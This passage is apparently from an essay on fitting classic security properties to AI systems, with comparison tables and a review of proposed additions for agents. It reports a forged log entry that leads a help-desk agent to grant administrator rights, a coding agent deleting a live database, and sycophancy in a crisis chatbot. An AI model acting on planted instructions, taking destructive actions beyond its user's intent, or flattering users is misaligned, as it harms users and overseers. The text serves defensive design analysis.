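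Confidentiality and authentication still apply to other parts of the same system. The phone should authenticate the publisher of the download, and users may want the documents they translate to stay private. A developer who writes "confidentiality: not applicable" has excluded too much, whereas "secrecy of the weights: not applicable, because they are public" is accurate. The developer also has to ask whether the weights need to be secret before publishing them, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If the training data included private letters, for example, keeping the weights secret would have given those letters some protection.

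Developers can sometimes remove what a security property would protect. Villa and colleagues argue that hiding training data from a model's users conflicts with making the model useful to them. They recommend leaving private data out of training, or fine-tuning on it and showing the results only to authorised people. VaultGemma's low trivia scores are consistent with this conflict, although its developers did limit memorisation while keeping the model somewhat useful. Leaving private data out is the more certain protection, because a model can't recite a patient's letter that it never trained on.

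### Properties that do harm

People may contact an anonymous crisis chatbot because nobody will learn who they are. *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, a guide to finding privacy risks, counts identifying someone who expected anonymity as a harm, and gives the example of a site that makes visitors verify a phone number before browsing. It also explains that non-repudiation can threaten privacy, because a user may need to be able to deny having done something.

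Suppose the crisis service introduces a login and loses 100 of its 1,000 monthly callers. Its score for having authentication rises from zero to 100%, and the score doesn't account for the lost callers. The pertinence weights in Stanton and Jensen's draft can't represent this harm either, because they are always positive, so more of a property raises the total.

The service can't send an ambulance to an anonymous caller because it doesn't know the address. It can invite a caller in immediate danger to share a location, and it can limit abuse by restricting the number of messages from one connection.

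A whistleblower who sends documents to a newspaper's AI tip line also has reason to avoid permanent proof. If the whistleblower signs each message with a registered key, an employer who obtains the messages can prove who sent them. The newspaper still needs to know that a second message comes from the same source. A code made with a shared key, which was poor evidence in the clinic's dispute over a dose, works well here because the newspaper can check it, but an outsider such as the employer can't use it to prove who sent the message. The whistleblower's writing style or access to the documents may still reveal who they are.

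Pursuing availability can do harm when a machine ought to stop. Suppose a drug pump shuts down for half an hour whenever its sensors disagree, which happens 20 times a year. Those ten hours of downtime leave it 99.89% available. A target of 99.9% allows only 8.76 hours, so the hospital could meet it by making the pump ignore three of the 20 disagreements. Mostafavi describes availability for agents as continuous service, which would make every safe stop a failure, but also recommends time limits that halt runaway agents. The older definition from Avižienis and colleagues, readiness for correct service, fits the pump better. A pump that can't determine the right dose isn't ready for correct service, even if it is running. The hospital should count safe stops separately and reduce them by repairing the sensors.

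A security property often helps some people and harms others. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March, which identified a traceability paradox. Investigators need a record of what a medical agent did, but that record may contain intimate details about patients, and keeping it can amount to surveillance. The paper's suggested remedies include giving people different levels of access to the record and keeping evidence for regulators longer than routine conversations. The property fits in this case, but the record should be designed to expose as little as possible.

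### Properties that hold but miss the danger

In *Practical Trustworthiness Model for DNN in Dedicated 6G Application*, Nechi, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2023) tested two small neural networks that help a receiver decode a radio signal by identifying how it was encoded. They flipped single bits in the weights at random. Flipping the most sensitive bit pushed accuracy below 50% in all but one tested layer. A hash of the weights would have revealed the change.

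They then left the weights unchanged and slightly altered the incoming signals, using eight standard attacks. Under the most damaging attack, the networks identified only about 6% of signals correctly, while any hash of the weights would still have matched. The signals were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how easily someone could do this over the air. Even without an attacker, heavy noise cut accuracy to 50% or less.

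Integrity of the weights is therefore worth having in this receiver but leaves the easier route open. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding through the weights and, independently, a 50% chance through the signals. The chance that at least one attack works is

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

If the owner reduces the risk to the weights from 10% to 1%, the total risk falls only to 50.5%. The owner would do better to test how well the networks work when signals are altered and to keep another way of identifying the encoding.

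### Dangers outside the list

Some dangers fall outside the five properties, however carefully a developer restates them. Jenkins and colleagues want the definition of a breach to include discriminatory outcomes, manipulation and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A crisis chatbot with intact weights, an encrypted connection and perfect uptime might still agree with a user who says nobody would miss them.

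A system can also do harm when it works properly but someone misuses it. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) treats such misuse as a separate cause of harm from attacks on the system. For example, a fraudster can use the offline translator to write to victims in their own language. The fraudster is a legitimate user of the software, so protecting it from tampering doesn't help the victims.

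### Five systems compared

The table applies the test to the translator, the crisis chatbot and three other systems. The music recommender suggests songs in a streaming app, based on what a listener has played. The diagnostic aid marks suspicious areas on X-rays for a hospital's radiologists. The payment agent pays bills from its user's bank account. "High", "medium" and "low" show how much the property should matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the system.

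| System | Integrity | Confidentiality | Authentication | Non-repudiation | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music recommender | Low: tampering leads to a bad song | Medium: listening habits can reveal moods or beliefs | Low: it mainly keeps listeners' histories apart | None: listeners don't need proof of a suggestion | Low: listeners can choose songs themselves |
| Hospital diagnostic aid | High: an altered image or model could hide a tumour | High: X-rays are medical records | High: only the hospital's staff and scanners should submit images | High: a lawsuit may depend on what the aid marked and who overruled it | Medium: radiologists can work without it, but more slowly |
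| Offline open-weight translator | High: an altered model could reverse a warning | None for the weights; high for private documents | None for users; high for the publisher of the download | None: users rarely need proof of who translated a text | Medium: a traveller may have no alternative, but there is no server to fail |
| Payment agent | High: a changed account number sends money to a thief | High: account details help fraudsters | High: the bank must know whose agent is paying, and the agent whom it is paying | High: any party may deny a payment | Medium: a late payment costs a fee, but a wrong one may be unrecoverable |
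| Anonymous crisis chatbot | High: a false emergency number could cost a life | High: callers may disclose things they have told nobody else | High for the service; harmful for callers | Useful for the chatbot's replies; harmful for callers' messages | High: a caller may not try twice |

Four of the 25 cells need two answers because the property fits one part of the system but not another. A checklist with one box per property would hide this. The crisis chatbot should prove its identity to callers without asking for theirs, so a buyer who marks it down for lacking user accounts is penalising a good design.

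The ratings also depend on who is relying on the system. The recommender's row shows the ratings for a listener. A songwriter whose income depends on recommendations has more to lose from tampering, and may want proof of how often the app suggested a song.

Changes to a system or its setting can alter a whole row. If the recommender starts buying concert tickets, it needs most of the security properties the payment agent needs. If the hospital cuts its radiology staff because the diagnostic aid works well, the aid's availability becomes as important as its integrity.

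### Should the list grow?

Researchers disagree about whether AI needs new security properties, but people have also proposed additions to the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability for ordinary software. Help Net Security's *A humble proposal* describes a retailer's employee who changed a supplier's bank details, which sent a payment to the wrong account, and then denied making the change. Authentication and non-repudiation cover that case. Lundgren and Möller (2017) go further in *Defining Information Security*. They argue that a definition based on the triad is both too broad and too narrow and neglects context and values, and they propose defining security as appropriate access instead. In the crisis service, it may be appropriate for nobody to have access to a caller's name, including the people who run the service.

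Several recent proposals extend the triad for AI. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of AI agents. Baek and colleagues still regard the triad as fundamental but add six properties, four of which they call kinds of integrity. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add five objectives, including agency control, meaning that a model can't exceed its user's intent, its tools' permissions or its organisation's policy. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust, meaning that the system's claims hold up when checked, and autonomy, meaning that people keep control of their own decisions.

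Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, propose contextual security, under which an agent's action is secure only if four conditions hold at every step: an authorised source gave the command, the overall goal is authorised, the action serves that goal, and information stays within its permitted boundaries. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) likewise defines security as a relation between an action and its context, rather than a quality of the action itself.

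One way to test an addition is to rewrite it as an old property applied to a new object and see what is left over:

| Addition | Proposed by | Old property, new object | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and knowledge integrity | Baek and colleagues | Integrity of the agent's memory and documents | Nothing |
| Source authorisation | Siu and colleagues | Authentication and authorisation of whoever gives a command | Nothing |
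| Data isolation | Siu and colleagues | Confidentiality between users, tasks and sessions, plus integrity of memory | Nothing |
| Task alignment | Siu and colleagues | Authorisation of the overall goal | Goals that the agent adopts by itself |
| Action alignment | Siu and colleagues | Authorisation of each action | Whether a permitted action serves the goal |
| Agency control | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Authorisation to use each tool | Whether the action is what the user meant |
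| Oversight and accountability | Baek and colleagues | Non-repudiation of the agent's actions | A supervisor's ability to notice and stop them |
| Trust | Aydin | Data quality and integrity of sources | Whether the system reasons soundly from them |
| Autonomy | Aydin | None | People's control of their own decisions |
| Physical safety | Baek and colleagues | None | Injury or damage from authorised actions |

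Siu and colleagues accept that their four conditions are not new, and trace each one to a question about authorisation in older computer systems. They complain that research on agents has instead judged commands by whether they look harmful. To support this criticism, one of them wrote a plausible legitimate reason for each of the 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two collections used to test agents. For instance, forwarding a security code to an outsider might mean sending a login code to a trusted partner.

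This shows that the wording of a command can't settle whether it is an attack, but the wording can still be evidence. Suppose one command in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and 20% of attackers' commands but only 0.1% of genuine ones ask the agent to forward a security code. The chance that such a command is an attack is

(0.001 × 0.2) / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 17%

That is too low to justify refusing every such command, but high enough for the agent to ask its user first.

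In an example from Siu and colleagues, a help-desk agent investigates why a user called Bob can't log in. It reads a forged log entry that lists Bob as an administrator, adopts the goal of giving him administrator rights, grants them, and saves his new status in its memory. Siu and colleagues count this as a failure of all four conditions. By their own definition, however, granting the rights passes the action check, because that check compares an action only with the agent's current goal. Authentication, one of the older security properties, could have stopped the attack at the start if it had been applied to the log entry's sender.

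Action alignment matters more when there is no attacker. In another of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to free some storage space, and the agent deletes the company's live database. The user had authority to give the command, the goal was legitimate and the agent's account had permission to delete files. A narrower permission would have prevented the loss. Siu and colleagues accept that a fixed list of allowed actions would be enough if the operator could write down every pairing of action and task. With 200 kinds of task and 50 tools, the operator would have to consider 10,000 pairings, even before specifying which files each tool may touch. If nobody can write the permissions in advance, a person or a program has to judge whether each action serves the user's purpose. Agency control also requires this judgement, since the agent must do what its user meant. The judgement is the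 best candidate for a new requirement, because ordinary permission software doesn't make it.

In Aydin's 12,180 trials on seven AI architectures, prompts that emphasised verification made no measurable difference to some models' acceptance of planted errors, and increased the error rate in others by as much as 135%. When choosing controls for any of these additions, a buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a defence that protects one model will protect another.

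Some researchers would do more than add to the list. Abuadbba (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, would broaden AI security from protecting systems to preserving "behavioral integrity and intent". *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that agents that perform cognitive functions such as understanding and planning need a separate category of cognitive properties. These properties may well matter to users, but they are hard to state for particular parts of a system. A tester can check who changed a file much more easily than whether an agent understood it.

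By contrast, Villa and colleagues still consider the triad the most meaningful way to think about both the safety and the security of AI. Mostafavi restates it for agents, with integrity covering memory and tools, and availability covering agents stuck in endless loops. Kato and colleagues also put the triad at the centre of their map, and treat qualities such as fairness and explainability mainly as things harmed when an attacker breaches it. But fairness can fail without a breach. For example, a diagnostic aid trained mostly on men may miss disease in women.

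Keeping only the triad's three properties can also require stretching one term to cover several kinds of failure. Villa and colleagues, for example, count wrong answers as failures of integrity. *SoK* (2026) calls an attack that makes an agent produce harmful content a break of "policy integrity", even though such an attack does not need anyone to alter the policy.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about names. The practical difference is in what an assessor has to test and who has to fix a failure. Signatures and access tests can support narrow claims about integrity and authorisation, but claims about purpose, fairness and physical safety need tests of the system's behaviour. Listing these separately, with equal standing, prevents a good result on one kind of test from hiding a bad result on the other.

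### Guarding against excuses

If developers can decide which security properties fit their systems, they may drop the expensive ones. Suppose a protection costs $50,000 a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of $10 million in damage. It prevents an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so it is worth buying. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $20,000 a year, and it saves a net $30,000 a year by declaring the property irrelevant.

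Donati, Inverardi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond the Checklist* that treating trustworthiness as boxes to tick encourages superficial compliance, because trustworthiness depends on the context and the user. A better safeguard than a fixed list is to assume that every property applies until someone gives a good reason to leave it out, and to let others examine that reason. ETSI's standard and NIST's planned overlays already attach conditions to some omissions.

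The radio study shows why the reasons for omitting a property need checking. Nechi and colleagues found general lists of trustworthy qualities not specific enough and chose three for their networks: robustness to noise, sensitivity to changed weights, and security against altered signals. They left out transparency because the networks use no private data. That would be a reason to omit confidentiality, but engineers may still need transparency to understand why the networks misidentify about 30% of signals on average. They left out fairness because their dataset was balanced, but it was balanced across types of radio signal, which has little to do with fairness to people. A better reason would have been that the networks don't classify people. They gave no reasons for leaving out confidentiality and availability.

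NIST gives a more careful example, a privacy threat analysis of a project where people provide samples. NIST goes through nine data flows one at a time and records why particular threats don't apply. In one flow, the person has nothing to deny except having provided the sample, which the recipients have to know anyway. NIST also calls a disclosure unproblematic because it is inherent in the workflow. This reason is weaker, since a necessary disclosure can still go to too many people, but readers can challenge it because NIST wrote it down.

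Poretschkin and colleagues require the damage estimate to include harm to people affected by the system and indirect losses, such as those from a damaged reputation. They also require developers to look for risks beyond the ones listed.

A record of an omission should identify whoever would suffer if the decision turned out to be wrong. It also needs a reviewer who doesn't profit from the omission. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, outline a way of linking each concern to the people it involves and to an entry in a specific document. In their example of software that screens job applications, a legal expert checks the documents. For the crisis chatbot, the record might look like this:

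| The record should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The property and the part | Authentication of callers |
| Why it doesn't fit | Asking for names would drive away people who need help |
| The evidence | Answers from former callers, and experience at similar services |
| Who loses if this is wrong | Callers in immediate danger, and people kept waiting by prank calls |
| What replaces it | Limits on messages from one connection; an invitation to share a location |
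| Who decided and who reviewed it | The service's director; a reviewer chosen by a callers' group |
| When to reconsider | If abuse blocks genuine callers, or the chatbot starts arranging treatment |

It also helps to ask who gains from the omission. The crisis service makes its own work harder by not identifying callers, since it can't easily ban people who abuse it. Its reason is therefore more believable than that of a payment company that saves money by omitting signed records. The company may still be right, but it should have to produce stronger evidence.

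The last row of the record matters because a sound reason for leaving out a security property may no longer hold after the system changes. The translator needs no user accounts while it works offline. If an update adds online storage for translated documents, each user's files will need protection from other users, so the developer has to reconsider authentication before releasing the update.
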